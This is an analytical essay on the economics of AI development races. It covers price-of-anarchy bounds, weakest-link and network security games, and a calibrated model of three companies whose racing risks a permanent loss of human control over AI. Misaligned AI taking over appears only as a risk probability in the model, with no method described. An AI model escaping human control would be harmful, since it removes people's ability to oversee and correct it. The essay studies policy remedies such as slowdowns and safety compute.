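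Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand proved a more general limit for computer networks in which one user's spending on security partly protects the others. The price of anarchy is at most 1 plus the ratio of the protection a user's spending gives everyone else to the protection it gives that user, taken for the user with the highest ratio. If a unit of that user's spending is worth a tenth of a unit to each of 20 neighbours, the limit is 3. If it protects everyone equally, the limit is again N. The result requires diminishing returns to precaution and assumes that money is the only cost.

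*Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) models users who all depend on their total effort but have different costs of effort. Only the user with the lowest cost exerts effort, both in equilibrium and at the optimum, but that user exerts less in equilibrium. The paper then proposes a mechanism that makes every equilibrium optimal, which lowers the price of anarchy to 1.

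The size of the gap can depend more on how individual efforts combine than on the number of contestants. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares systems whose safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts with systems whose safety depends on the smallest effort, such as a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. When safety depends on the sum, identical contestants provide the same total however many there are, while the optimal total rises with their number, as in the free-riding example. When safety depends on the smallest effort, identical contestants have a range of equilibria, and the best one is optimal for any number of contestants. Each contestant will match the others' effort until its own benefit from doing more no longer covers its own cost, which is also where the planner would stop.

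Varian gives no bound on the ratio, but we can calculate the ratio for a version of the free-riding example in which the risk is e^(−x), where x is the smallest amount that any contestant spends. In the best equilibrium, every contestant spends 4.6, the risk is 1%, and each bears a total cost of 5.6. This is also the joint optimum, so the price of stability is 1. In the worst equilibrium, nobody spends anything, because a contestant who spent alone would not lower the risk. The catastrophe is then certain and costs each contestant 100, so the price of anarchy is 100/5.6, or about 18.

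When contestants' costs differ, even the best equilibrium has too little precaution. If precaution costs one of three contestants four times as much as it costs each of the other two, that contestant stops reducing risk at 4%, and the others gain nothing by taking more precaution. A planner would use the average cost and stop at 2%. The price of stability is still only about 1.06.

Varian considers the best of these equilibria the natural one to expect because everyone prefers it. It is also the only outcome when contestants choose in turn and see earlier choices. Both arguments assume that nobody gains from being the weakest link, but in a race somebody usually does. Polborn's contest, for instance, can have both a mild equilibrium and a totally reckless one.

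The inoculation game of Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy, which models the spread of a computer virus, gives the least reassuring results. Each of n players occupies a point in a network and decides whether to pay for protection. An infection then starts at a random point and spreads to every unprotected player it can reach through other unprotected players.

Suppose 100 players form a star, with one hub linked to 99 others who are not linked to each other. Infection costs a player 100 and protection costs 101, so nobody buys protection. Wherever the infection starts, it reaches everyone, for a total loss of 10,000. If only the hub had protection, an infection that started elsewhere would stop with its first victim. Each of the other 99 players would then have a 1 in 100 chance of infection, an expected loss of 1, and the total would be 101 + 99 = 200. The price of anarchy is therefore 10,000/200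 = 50, and the price of stability is the same because no other equilibrium exists. The hub doesn't buy protection because it would pay 101 to save itself 100, and it ignores the 9,801 it would save the other players.

In general, the price of anarchy in this game can grow in proportion to the number of players, n. In *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023) proved that if no player has more than Δ neighbours, it is at most of the order of √(nΔ). For 10,000 players with at most four neighbours each, √(nΔ) is 200, compared with an n of 10,000, although the result leaves out a constant factor. In a star, Δ is n − 1, so the limit is again of the order of n.

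The better figure does not carry over to a race with a shared catastrophe, where one player's carelessness can directly harm all the others, however careful they are. In the inoculation game, a player who buys protection is safe whatever the others do, and in a sparse network one player's carelessness can directly reach only a few others.

The price of anarchy doesn't always grow with the number of players either. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* studies several defenders who face an attacker. It finds that the price of anarchy rises in proportion to the number of defenders in simple models but tends to a constant in a more general model. The unlimited growth is a special case in which several parameters are exactly zero.

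There appears to be no published bound on the price of anarchy for contests with a shared catastrophe. The argument that limited the free-riding ratio to N no longer holds once there is a prize. A contestant might refuse a unit of precaution that would reduce its own expected harm by 10, because the same unit would reduce its expected winnings by 15. There is then no limit on the total harm the unit would have prevented for everyone.

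No bound on the ratio can cover every such contest. The usual payoffs, like those in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), combine a prize for the winner with a loss for every player in a catastrophe. The sum of these payoffs can be zero or negative, and a ratio with that sum as its denominator has no upper limit. A useful bound would have to restrict either the probability of a catastrophe or its size relative to the prize, and so far nobody seems to have worked out which restrictions are enough.

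### Where ratios fail

The race between A and B shows what happens near zero. The planner's total stays at 10 however large the catastrophe is, but the total under mutual recklessness falls as the catastrophe gets worse.

| Each contestant's loss in a catastrophe | Total if both are reckless | Planner's total divided by this | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 150 | 0.7 | 14 | 9.3 |
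| 160 | 0.1 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 170 | −0.5 | −20 | 10.5 |
| 400 | −14.3 | −0.7 | 24.3 |

The welfare loss rises steadily down the table. The ratio rises sharply as the loss from a catastrophe approaches 162, turns negative beyond that, and then rises gradually towards zero as the catastrophe gets worse. The row with a ratio of 100 describes a race only slightly worse than the one above it, and the negative ratios have no useful meaning.

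Roughgarden and Tardos avoid negative ratios by considering only objectives that can't fall below zero. Measuring costs instead of payoffs meets this condition, but by their convention the ratio is infinite when the equilibrium cost is positive and the planner's cost is zero. If we count only the expected harm from the catastrophe, A and B suffer 6 in equilibrium and nothing under the planner, so their price of anarchy is infinite, and it would still be infinite if recklessness carried a risk of one in a billion.

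Contests can have this problem even without a catastrophe. *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes* (2022) gives an example with two players and two contests. Each contest awards a prize slightly larger than 2 to whoever does its task, which takes a player 1 unit of effort. Both players do both tasks, for a total effort of 4. If each did a different task, they would collect the same prizes with a total effort of 2. When each prize is 2.01, their combined net gain is 0.02 instead of the possible 2.02, a ratio of 101. When each prize is 2.001, the ratio rises to 1,001, although the players still waste 2 units of effort.

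Ratios also change when we add a constant to everyone's payoff. If A and B each receive an extra 100 whatever happens, neither has any reason to behave differently and the welfare loss is still 6.3, but the totals become 210 and 203.7, and the price of anarchy falls from 2.7 to 1.03. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an access road that every driver must take before choosing a route. If the drivers in the example from 1920 first had to spend nine hours on such a road, the average journey would take 10 hours in equilibrium and 9.75 under the planner. The price of anarchy would fall from 1.33 to 1.03, though drivers would still waste an average of 15 minutes each.

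Constants in the cost formula can also raise the ratio. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that needs one second to reset between tasks. The first task takes 1 second and each later one takes 2, so x tasks take 2x − 1 seconds. This formula is never negative for one or more tasks, but the classic theorems exclude it because it gives −1 when x is zero. Those theorems limit the price of anarchy to at most 5/2 when costs follow a straight line and each user is large enough to affect the others. Once formulas like 2x − 1 are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two users who have two options each.

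For a race, choosing the constant means choosing which outcome counts as zero. We could measure a firm's payoff from its current value, from bankruptcy or from the catastrophe, and expected-utility theory gives no reason to prefer any of them. Shilov and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring everyone's gains from a fixed reference point, such as an outcome so bad that people would leave the system.

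In a race with a shared catastrophe, the obvious reference point is the catastrophe itself. Measured from there, A's payoff under mutual care is 5 + 100 = 105. Under mutual recklessness it is 0.97 × 105, because A gets the 105 only if there is no catastrophe. The ratio is 1/0.97, or about 1.03, and it would be the same if the loss from the catastrophe were a million. The ratio no longer depends on an arbitrary constant, but in this example it reflects only the 3% risk, not how much is at stake.

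The units of each contestant's payoff cause a similar problem. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example in which tripling one player's payoffs does not change the equilibrium but raises the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8. They avoid this by multiplying the players' gains together instead of adding them, which gives 9/4 in both cases. Adding payoffs in dollars also avoids the ambiguity, if we are willing to treat a dollar lost by a large company as equal to a dollar lost by a poor outsider. The welfare loss depends on the same judgement, since it also adds different people's payoffs.

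When there are several equilibria, the worst and the best can be so far apart that neither describes the game by itself. In the weakest-link example, the ratio was 18 for the worst equilibrium and 1 for the best. Roughgarden and Tardos note that nobody has found a meaningful and workable way to define a typical equilibrium, which makes it hard to use an average over equilibria as a compromise.

Piliouras and colleagues prove that in the traffic games behind some of the classic bounds, the worst equilibrium is unstable. Drivers who gradually adjusted their routes would almost never end up there, so the price of anarchy, which is based on the worst equilibrium, makes traffic look worse than it is likely to be.

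We can't dismiss the worst equilibrium of a race on these grounds. If A and B are both reckless, either would lose 4.85 by becoming careful alone. In the weakest-link example, a contestant who spent on precaution when nobody else did would protect no one. In both cases, gradual adjustment would lead the contestants back to recklessness.

### Which measure answers which question

The price of anarchy was designed to show whether a race needs any intervention. A proof that it is close to 1 would show that the race needs none, whichever equilibrium it reaches, but no such proof is available for races with a shared catastrophe. A large price of anarchy is weaker evidence that intervention is needed, because it may reflect one bad equilibrium that the contestants could avoid, or a total payoff that happens to be near zero.

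Comparing the price of anarchy with the price of stability helps show whether an agreement could work without an enforcer. If only the price of anarchy is high, as in the weakest-link example, the contestants mainly need a way to agree on the better equilibrium and trust each other to stick to it. If both are high, as in the star network, talking won't be enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs.

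The welfare loss is the right measure for deciding how much a remedy may cost. In the free-riding example with outsiders, it would be worth paying up to 995 for a regulator who could bring about the planner's outcome. With three contestants and no outsiders, the same regulator would be worth at most 0.9. The ratio can't be used to set this limit, because a ratio of 1.13 could correspond to a loss of 0.9 or of 900 billion.

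The probability gap is the easiest measure to explain, and people can use it without assigning a value to the catastrophe unless they have to say what risk the planner would accept. It should be reported with both probabilities, because cutting a risk from 6% to 1% removes most of the danger, while cutting one from 95% to 90% removes very little, even though both close a gap of 5 percentage points.

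The racing wedge is the measure to start with when setting a tax, a fine or a required delay, because those decisions depend on the incentive at the margin. It is a poor predictor of how far behaviour would move, which depends on how much the extra time can improve safety.

For most races with a shared catastrophe, the clearest way to report the gap is to give the risk in each equilibrium, the risk under a specified planner, and the welfare loss in each equilibrium relative to the planner's outcome. A cost ratio is a reasonable addition when every cost is positive and zero has a natural meaning, as when the costs are expected harm and money spent on precaution.

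## What causes the gap, and how large is it in a calibrated AI race?

Gan's model of competing AI companies is detailed enough to quantify the gap and each of its causes. Gan follows three identical companies through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which can begin at any of the companies and leaves all of them with nothing.

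Each company chooses once, at the start, what share x of its computing power ("compute") to use for making its AI more capable. It always uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. In the model, a company can therefore take precautions only by lowering x, which makes it finish later.

### From the research share to the risk

Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies choose. Research speeds up with the square root of the compute behind it, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten over the whole period. A company has to do the same total amount of research whichever x it chooses, and this fixes its finishing date. With Gan's baseline numbers, the takeoff period lasts

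T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.29/√x)

months. At x = 50% it lasts 18 months. Halving x to 25% adds only 4.1 months, because a slower company does more of its research later, when it has more compute. Long delays require very deep cuts. To finish in 30 months, a company has to cut x to 7.7%, and to finish in 69 months it has to cut x to 0.06%.

The hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, has two sources. State hazard comes from having an AI of a given capability in use, so it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares them to two dangers of climbing a mountain, the danger of each day spent high up and the danger of each stretch climbed.

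Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts all later hazard by about 64%. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When all three companies choose x = 50%, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

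Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each level of capability is reached, but it also adds months of exposure at each level. Gan calls the net reduction in H from finishing one month later the value of a month. At x = 50%, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.11 and the extra exposure raises it by almost 0.03, so the value of a month is 0.083, or 8.3%. A reduction of that size would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25% to a little over 27%.

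Each extra month of delay is worth less as the companies slow down, because the safety knowledge they already have leaves less hazard to remove. That knowledge cuts the hazard to about 21% of what it would otherwise be after 18 months, and to about 0.3% after 69 months.

### What a month's delay costs

The prize goes to one company, and finishing earlier improves the chance of winning it. Gan models this as a logit contest, in which each company's chance is proportional to e^(−κT), where T is its finishing time in months and κ measures how much a lead matters. The odds between two companies therefore depend on the lead in months, whereas in Polborn's contest they depend on the ratio of the contestants' strengths. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 1.078, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two rivals that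 are level with each other would win 55% of the time.

A company's expected payoff is the product of three things:

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (prize × chance of winning + B).

The first is the probability that no catastrophe happens. The second discounts later payoffs at a rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. In the third, B is the company's value without the prize. The prize is worth 3B, so the total industry value, which is the three companies plus the prize, is 6B, and the prize's share of it, m, is one half.

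Suppose all three companies are level and one considers finishing a month later. Before the delay, it has a one-in-three chance at 3B and an expected payoff of 2B if there is no catastrophe. The delay lowers its chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.05B, or 2.5%. Discounting reduces it by another 0.25%, so the company will delay only if this improves everyone's chance of survival by at least 2.75%.

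Gan assumes that each company's research contributes a third of the industry's hazard. If one company delays by a month, H falls by only a third of the value of a month. For its own delay to bring a 2.75% improvement, the value of a month must be at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%, a threshold Gan calls a hurdle.

A planner who delays all three companies together faces a much lower hurdle. No company's chance of winning changes, so the only loss is the 0.25% from discounting, and H falls by the full value of a month. Gan also considers companies that choose separately but draw lots for the prize. Each then loses only 0.25% from a delay but gets only a third of the hazard reduction from a common delay, so its hurdle is 0.75%.

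| Who decides, and how the prize is awarded | Hurdle | Baseline, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Planner for the contestants (joint optimum) | r | 0.25 |
| Separate companies, prize by lot | Nr | 0.75 |
| Separate companies, prize by contest | Nr + κ(N − 1)m | 8.25 |

In each case, the companies slow down until the value of a month falls to the hurdle. The racing wedge is the 8-percentage-point difference between the first and last hurdles.

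### Why the two causes multiply

The racing hurdle can also be written as

N × (r + κ(N − 1)m/N).

The term in brackets is what a company loses by delaying for a month, including the chance of winning that it gives up to rivals. This is multiplied by N because the company counts only 1/N of the hazard that its speed adds. The hazard externality therefore multiplies the company's whole private gain from speed, most of which comes from prize-stealing.

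We can see how much this matters by splitting the hurdle into four parts.

| Part of the racing hurdle | Formula | Baseline, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Added by the hazard externality alone | (N − 1)r | 0.5 |
| Added by prize-stealing alone | κ(N − 1)m/N | 2.5 |
| Added only when both are present | κ(N − 1)²m/N | 5.0 |

Of the 8 points in the wedge, 5 exist only because the contest and the hazard externality operate together. Gan counts these 5 points as part of the contest's contribution, which comes to 7.5 points, or 94% of the wedge. That figure measures the effect of removing the contest while the hazard externality remains. If a law instead made each company bear the full hazard of its own research, the hurdle would fall from 8.25% to 2.75%, which would remove 69% of the wedge. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either remedy would eliminate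 the 5 joint points, so both percentages include them.

### The baseline results

The next table gives the outcome under each combination of causes. The last column shows the contestants' combined expected payoff, calculated from Gan's formula, if the prize and the three companies are together worth 100 today.

| Causes at work | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe | Contestants' expected payoff |
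|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the race) | 50% | 18 | 75% | 24 |
| Prize-stealing only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% | 61 |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 77 |
| Neither (joint optimum) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 79 |

The probability gap between the race and the joint optimum is 69 percentage points, and the welfare loss is 55% of industry value. In this model, a contestant loses everything it has in a catastrophe but no more, so payoffs can't be negative and the price of anarchy has a clear meaning. It is at least 3.3 and could be higher, because Gan's numerical searches confirm that the race is an equilibrium but don't rule out a worse one.

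The contestants themselves would gain a great deal from slowing down together, even though the joint optimum makes them wait more than four years longer for the prize. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that delay reduces the prize's present value only a little. A milder slowdown would give them most of the benefit. Going from 55 months to 69 halves the remaining risk but adds only about 2 to their payoff.

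### A rule limited to 12 months' delay

A planner who also faced a rival outside the group might not be able to wait 69 months. If the delay is capped at 12 months, the best rule sets the research share at 7.7% and leaves the 47% risk mentioned earlier. It raises the contestants' expected payoff from 24 to 49, recovering a little under half of the welfare loss.

The 12-month limit comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress depends on copying American models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its compute, about nine times as much as China's, and that a slowdown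 might reduce America's overall speed only slightly or not at all. If so, 12 months may be too strict a limit.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. Gan's formula gives a delay in the same range, with a cut from 50% to 15% adding about seven months. The estimates start from different dates, so we shouldn't expect them to match exactly.

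There is more agreement that a year is not enough to make the risk small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Lifland (2026) writes that a very small risk would require many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Gan's joint optimum adds 51 months to the race and still leaves a 6% risk. This only weakly supports Lifland's view, because Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

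### How much does the contest explain?

If we remove the causes one at a time and measure how far the risk falls, the share of the 69-point gap attributed to each cause depends on the order of removal.

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. This closes 63 percentage points, or 91% of the gap, and leaves 6 points for the hazard externality. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Gan reports the average of the two shares for the contest, 65%. This average, known as the Shapley value, is a standard way to divide a joint effect between its causes, but it doesn't predict the effect of any actual policy.

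The share of the gap attributed to each effect depends on the order in which they are added, because their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Starting from the joint optimum, the hazard externality alone would raise the risk by 6 points and prize-stealing alone would raise it by 27. Together they raise it by 69, so about 36 points, just over half the gap, appear only when both are present.

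For someone choosing between remedies, it is more useful to know how far each would lower risk from its level in the race. Awarding the prize without regard to speed would remove 63 points of risk, and making each company bear all the hazard of its own research would remove 42. Both reductions are large, and neither remedy requires the other.

The result is similar for the contestants' payoffs. Removing the contest first recovers 96% of the welfare loss and removing it second recovers about a third, for an average of roughly 64%.

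### If the hazard is lower

The 75% risk is at the high end of the estimates Gan considers. Gan's lower estimate is 25%, the probability the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. For this estimate, Gan refits the model so that the companies still choose x = 50%.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, % a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
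| Probability of catastrophe at the joint optimum | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Probability gap, percentage points | 69 | 21 |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The contestants still race much faster than is best for them jointly, but the gap is less than a third as large. The joint optimum now takes about 48 months instead of 69. The contestants' expected payoff is 72 in the race and 85 at the joint optimum, so the ratio between them falls from 3.3 to 1.2.

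The contest also explains less of the gap, because of how the model is fitted. With less total hazard, each month of delay removes less of it, so companies need less incentive to race at 50%. Discounting and the hazard externality still supply 0.75% a month, which leaves only about 1% for the contest, compared with 7.5% before. The fitted κ falls from 0.075 to a little under 0.01, so a year's lead now improves a company's odds by about 12% instead of multiplying them by 2.5. The lower figure for the contest is therefore partly a result of assuming a less decisive contest.

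At 25%, the hazard externality alone would produce about 31% of the gap and prize-stealing alone 20%, so about half the gap still requires both. That conclusion seems safer than any single percentage for the contest.

### The imposed racing speed

The 75% risk in the race is an input to the model. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on research and finish in 18 months, then chooses κ to make this an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how strong the incentives would have to be for companies to race this fast, but it isn't evidence that they will.

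The assumed research share is not far from what AI companies spend now. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, collects estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, though this includes serving free users. These figures describe companies before the takeoff period and count some safety work as research. If the research share in the race were 25% or 75% instead, the race's risk would be 66% or 79%, respectively, and removing the contest first would still close about nine tenths of the gap.

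A more serious problem is that Gan calculates the contest's contribution as a residual. At x = 50%, a month is worth 8.3%, discounting and the hazard externality together contribute 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Any other motive for speed would reduce the contest's share.

Suppose the companies discounted the future at 2.75% a month, or about 33% a year. This rate is high, but some investors in young companies ask for similar returns. With N = 3, discounting and the hazard externality would then together contribute 8.25%, enough to produce the same race without any contest. A planner using the same discount rate would stop at 3.1% research and accept a 33% risk. The gap would be 42 percentage points, all due to the hazard externality.

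Mistaken beliefs could have a similar effect. If the companies thought that full speed carried a risk of about 12% when the true figure was 75%, they would choose 50% research even if a lottery decided who won the prize. Gan's model leaves out such mistakes and the revenue companies earn during the takeoff period.

The fit also identifies only the product of κ and m, so a modest prize in a decisive contest fits as well as a large prize in a less decisive one. Halving either κ or m while holding the other fixed lowers the risk in the race to about 49%.

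### Where the fit fails

No positive κ makes 50% research an equilibrium when the full-speed risk is below about 12%. At a risk of 10%, the value of a month is 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that already comes from discounting and the hazard externality, so the companies would choose more than 50% research even without a contest. Removing the contest first closes less of the gap as the assumed risk falls towards 12%, with the share dropping from 69% to 58% at a risk of 20%, to 35% at 15%, and then to zero.

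This limit matters because surveys of AI researchers, as Gan notes, find median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably replies that those estimates include futures without a full-speed takeoff, and that the risk given such a takeoff should be higher, but this doesn't establish how much higher. A reader who puts the full-speed risk at 10% can't use Gan's decomposition.

The fit fails for a different reason when the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. If the same 75% risk is packed into nine months, each month of use is more dangerous. At 50% research, a month's delay still lowers H by 0.11 through extra knowledge but raises it by 0.064 through extra exposure, so the value of a month is only about 4.6%. That value peaks at 16% research and falls as research increases further. Fitting κ to the 50% share then makes 50% a company's worst choice instead of its best. If its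 rivals chose 50%, the company would do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as it could.

Short takeoffs can still produce a dangerous race. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and lets the companies respond, they race at the maximum of 95% research for takeoffs of 9 or 12 months. The risk is then 77% to 79%, compared with 8% to 10% at the joint optimum, and removing the contest first still closes over 90% of the gap. Short takeoffs are quite possible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. For a 36-month takeoff, the fit works and the gap is 71 points, close to the baseline.

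### Fixed safety effort

The companies in Gan's race always spend 5% of their compute on safety research. This makes slowing down look like the only way to reduce the risk, and it makes the necessary slowdown look longer than it is.

Two related calculations, which use the same takeoff model but consider a regulator and one company with no race, show how much the assumption matters. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan moves compute from customers to safety research, most of it early in the takeoff period. This cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without any delay, but customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period.

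In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan allows a 12-month delay, during which the company puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it spends the rest on safety too. The risk falls to 8%, even though safety research is somewhat less productive than in the race model, where the best rule leaves a 47% risk after the same delay. The drawback is that customers get nothing for the first two years.

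Most of that 47% therefore comes from holding safety research at 5%, and a planner free to change it could achieve far more in a year. We can't measure the gap by just replacing 47% with 8%, because competing companies might also do more safety research if they could. When Gan requires all three companies to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they raise research from 50% to 75%. The risk in the race falls only to 54%, while the joint optimum has a risk of 4%. The gap is still about 50 points, but nobody has yet worked out how large it would be if the companies chose both shares themselves.

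The companies and the planner also can't change x during the takeoff period. For the companies, this rules out the mutual restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The AI Futures Project criticises constant limits on research compute because most of the delay they produce comes early, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety work. Gan's joint optimum is a limit of this type, so a planner who could vary it might do better. In Gan's model, however, early delays are more valuable than this criticism suggests, because a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability and protects everything that follows.

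### Judgments behind the inputs

Four of the inputs come from a scenario that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". It has three companies, an 18-month takeoff, a 75% risk at full speed, and a 40% risk if outside assessors limited how much danger each company could create. Gan uses the 40% figure to work out how productive safety research is, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction. The AI Futures Project didn't make that assumption, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research this way.

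If safety research were 25% more productive than Gan assumes, the risk at 50% research would be 63% instead of 75%. But the companies would then increase their research share to 61%, which would raise the risk to 66%. If safety research were 25% less productive, they would race at maximum speed, with a risk of 89%. At half the assumed productivity, Gan's search finds no equilibrium in which all three companies make the same choice. The risk at the joint optimum stays between about 5% and 7% when productivity is 25% higher or lower, so most of the uncertainty about the gap comes from the risk in the race.

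### Who is missing from the standard

Gan's planner counts only the payoffs of the three companies. For them, losing control of AI is no worse than bankruptcy, since either one reduces their payoff to zero. The 69-month delay is therefore the best one for the companies jointly. It doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders, or for what customers lose by waiting. Customers get almost 95% of compute at the joint optimum, but they have to wait an extra 51 months for the most capable AI.

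## How does the gap grow with the prize?

Gan's baseline fixes the prize at half of industry value, so it gives the gap for only one prize size. Polborn's contest is simple enough that a single formula gives the gap for a prize of any size.

### Polborn's formula

Each of N contestants decides how far to loosen the restraints on its technology, and the loosest choice sets the risk for everyone. Loosening does not directly reduce a contestant's payoff, and it makes the technology stronger, which improves the chance of winning by more when the decisiveness a is higher. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a prize worth v. If there is one, each contestant loses 1, so v = 0.1 means the prize is worth a tenth of that loss.

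Unless contestants randomise, they all choose the same restraints in equilibrium. A contestant that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restraints to match that rival's. A shared level of restraint is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no contestant would gain by loosening further.

Suppose everyone is level and one contestant loosens its restraints by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by a(N − 1)/N² percentage points, which is 0.75 points when N is 2 and a is 3. The chance that everyone survives falls by ε percent. A catastrophe would cost this contestant 1 and also its one-in-N chance at the prize, for a total of 1 + v/N. It has no reason to go further once the cost matches the gain:

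a × v × (N − 1)/N² = ε × (1 + v/N)

Polborn calls ε the survival elasticity. In his worked example, the risk p rises in a straight line from zero as restraints loosen. Loosening by 1% then raises p by 1% of itself, which lowers the chance of survival by p/(1 − p) percent. So ε equals the odds of a catastrophe, and the safest equilibrium has

p/(1 − p) = a × v × (N − 1) / (N × (N + v)).

A planner who counted only the contestants' payoffs would choose zero risk, because somebody wins the prize however strict their precautions are. The gap in catastrophe probability is therefore p itself. With two contestants, the joint welfare loss is p × (2 + v). The next table gives the results for N = 2 and a = 3.

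| Prize (v) | Risk in the safest equilibrium | Planner's total payoff | Equilibrium total payoff | Joint loss | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.14 | undefined |
| 1 | 33% | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 10 | 56% | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 100 | 60% | 100 | 39 | 61 | 2.5 |

As the prize grows, the risk rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 60%, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. When the prize is small, a contestant's loss from a catastrophe is close to 1, so doubling the prize nearly doubles the gain from loosening precautions but adds little to that loss. When the prize is very large, most of what a contestant stands to lose is its chance of winning. Doubling the prize then nearly doubles both the gain and the loss, so contestants hardly change their behaviour.

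The joint loss keeps rising because each percentage point of risk now applies to a larger prize. Between the last two rows, the risk rises by 4 percentage points and the loss grows ninefold. The price of stability falls from 3 to 2.5 over the same range, so anyone who looked only at this ratio would wrongly conclude that the larger prize made the problem milder.

When v is below 1, the contestants' total payoff is negative, and both would be better off if the prize did not exist. As with A and B, dropping out wouldn't protect either of them from the risk the other creates.

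### How far the formula holds

The formula gives the safest equilibrium, but in this two-contestant example every looser common level is also an equilibrium, up to the loosest restraints the technology allows. If those carry a 90% risk, the worst equilibrium has a 90% risk whether the prize is 0.1 or 10. A bigger prize removes only the safer equilibria. At v = 0.1, two contestants who trusted each other could hold the risk at 7% or 20%, but at v = 1 neither would be an equilibrium.

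The derivation also tested only small changes, but with two contestants and risk that rises in a straight line, a contestant that would lose by loosening its precautions a little would also lose by loosening them a lot. Once it is ahead, each further step adds less to its chance of winning, while the risk keeps rising at the same rate. At v = 1, for example, each contestant's expected payoff is 0 in the safest equilibrium. If one contestant alone went from 33% to 40% risk, its expected payoff would fall to −0.02, and if it went to 67%, to −0.37.

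With more contestants, the formula can understate the equilibrium risk. For ten contestants, with a = 3 and v = 0.1, it gives a risk of 2.6% each. This is not an equilibrium, because a contestant that doubled its own risk to 5.2% would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 47% and be better off. The lowest common risk that no contestant would gain by exceeding, whether by a little or a lot, is about 3.4%. Polborn presents the formula only as a necessary condition and gives a separate test that covers large changes.

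The steep rise at small prizes depends partly on the assumption that risk increases in a straight line as restraints loosen. If doubling the looseness quadruples the risk, the odds in the formula halve. The risk at v = 10 is then 38% instead of 56%, and it levels off at 43% as the prize grows. Loosening restraints may also be completely safe up to some point, beyond which the danger starts suddenly. If contestants can safely loosen up to level 1, and each unit beyond that adds 50 percentage points of risk, the safest equilibrium has no risk until the prize reaches 1. At v = 10, its risk is 33%.

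When contestants value the prize differently, the one who values it most determines the risk in the safest equilibrium. If A values the prize at 0.1 and B at 1, that risk is 33%, the same as if both valued it at 1. B is willing to loosen its precautions that far, and A follows because being stricter wouldn't protect it. A's expected payoff falls from −0.02 to −0.30, though the prize is worth no more to A than before. An estimate of the gap based on the average value contestants place on winning would therefore be too low.

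### Decisiveness

The same formula shows what happens when the contest becomes more decisive. With two contestants, the risk in the safest equilibrium is as follows.

| Decisiveness (a) | v = 0.1 | v = 1 | v = 10 | Very large v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
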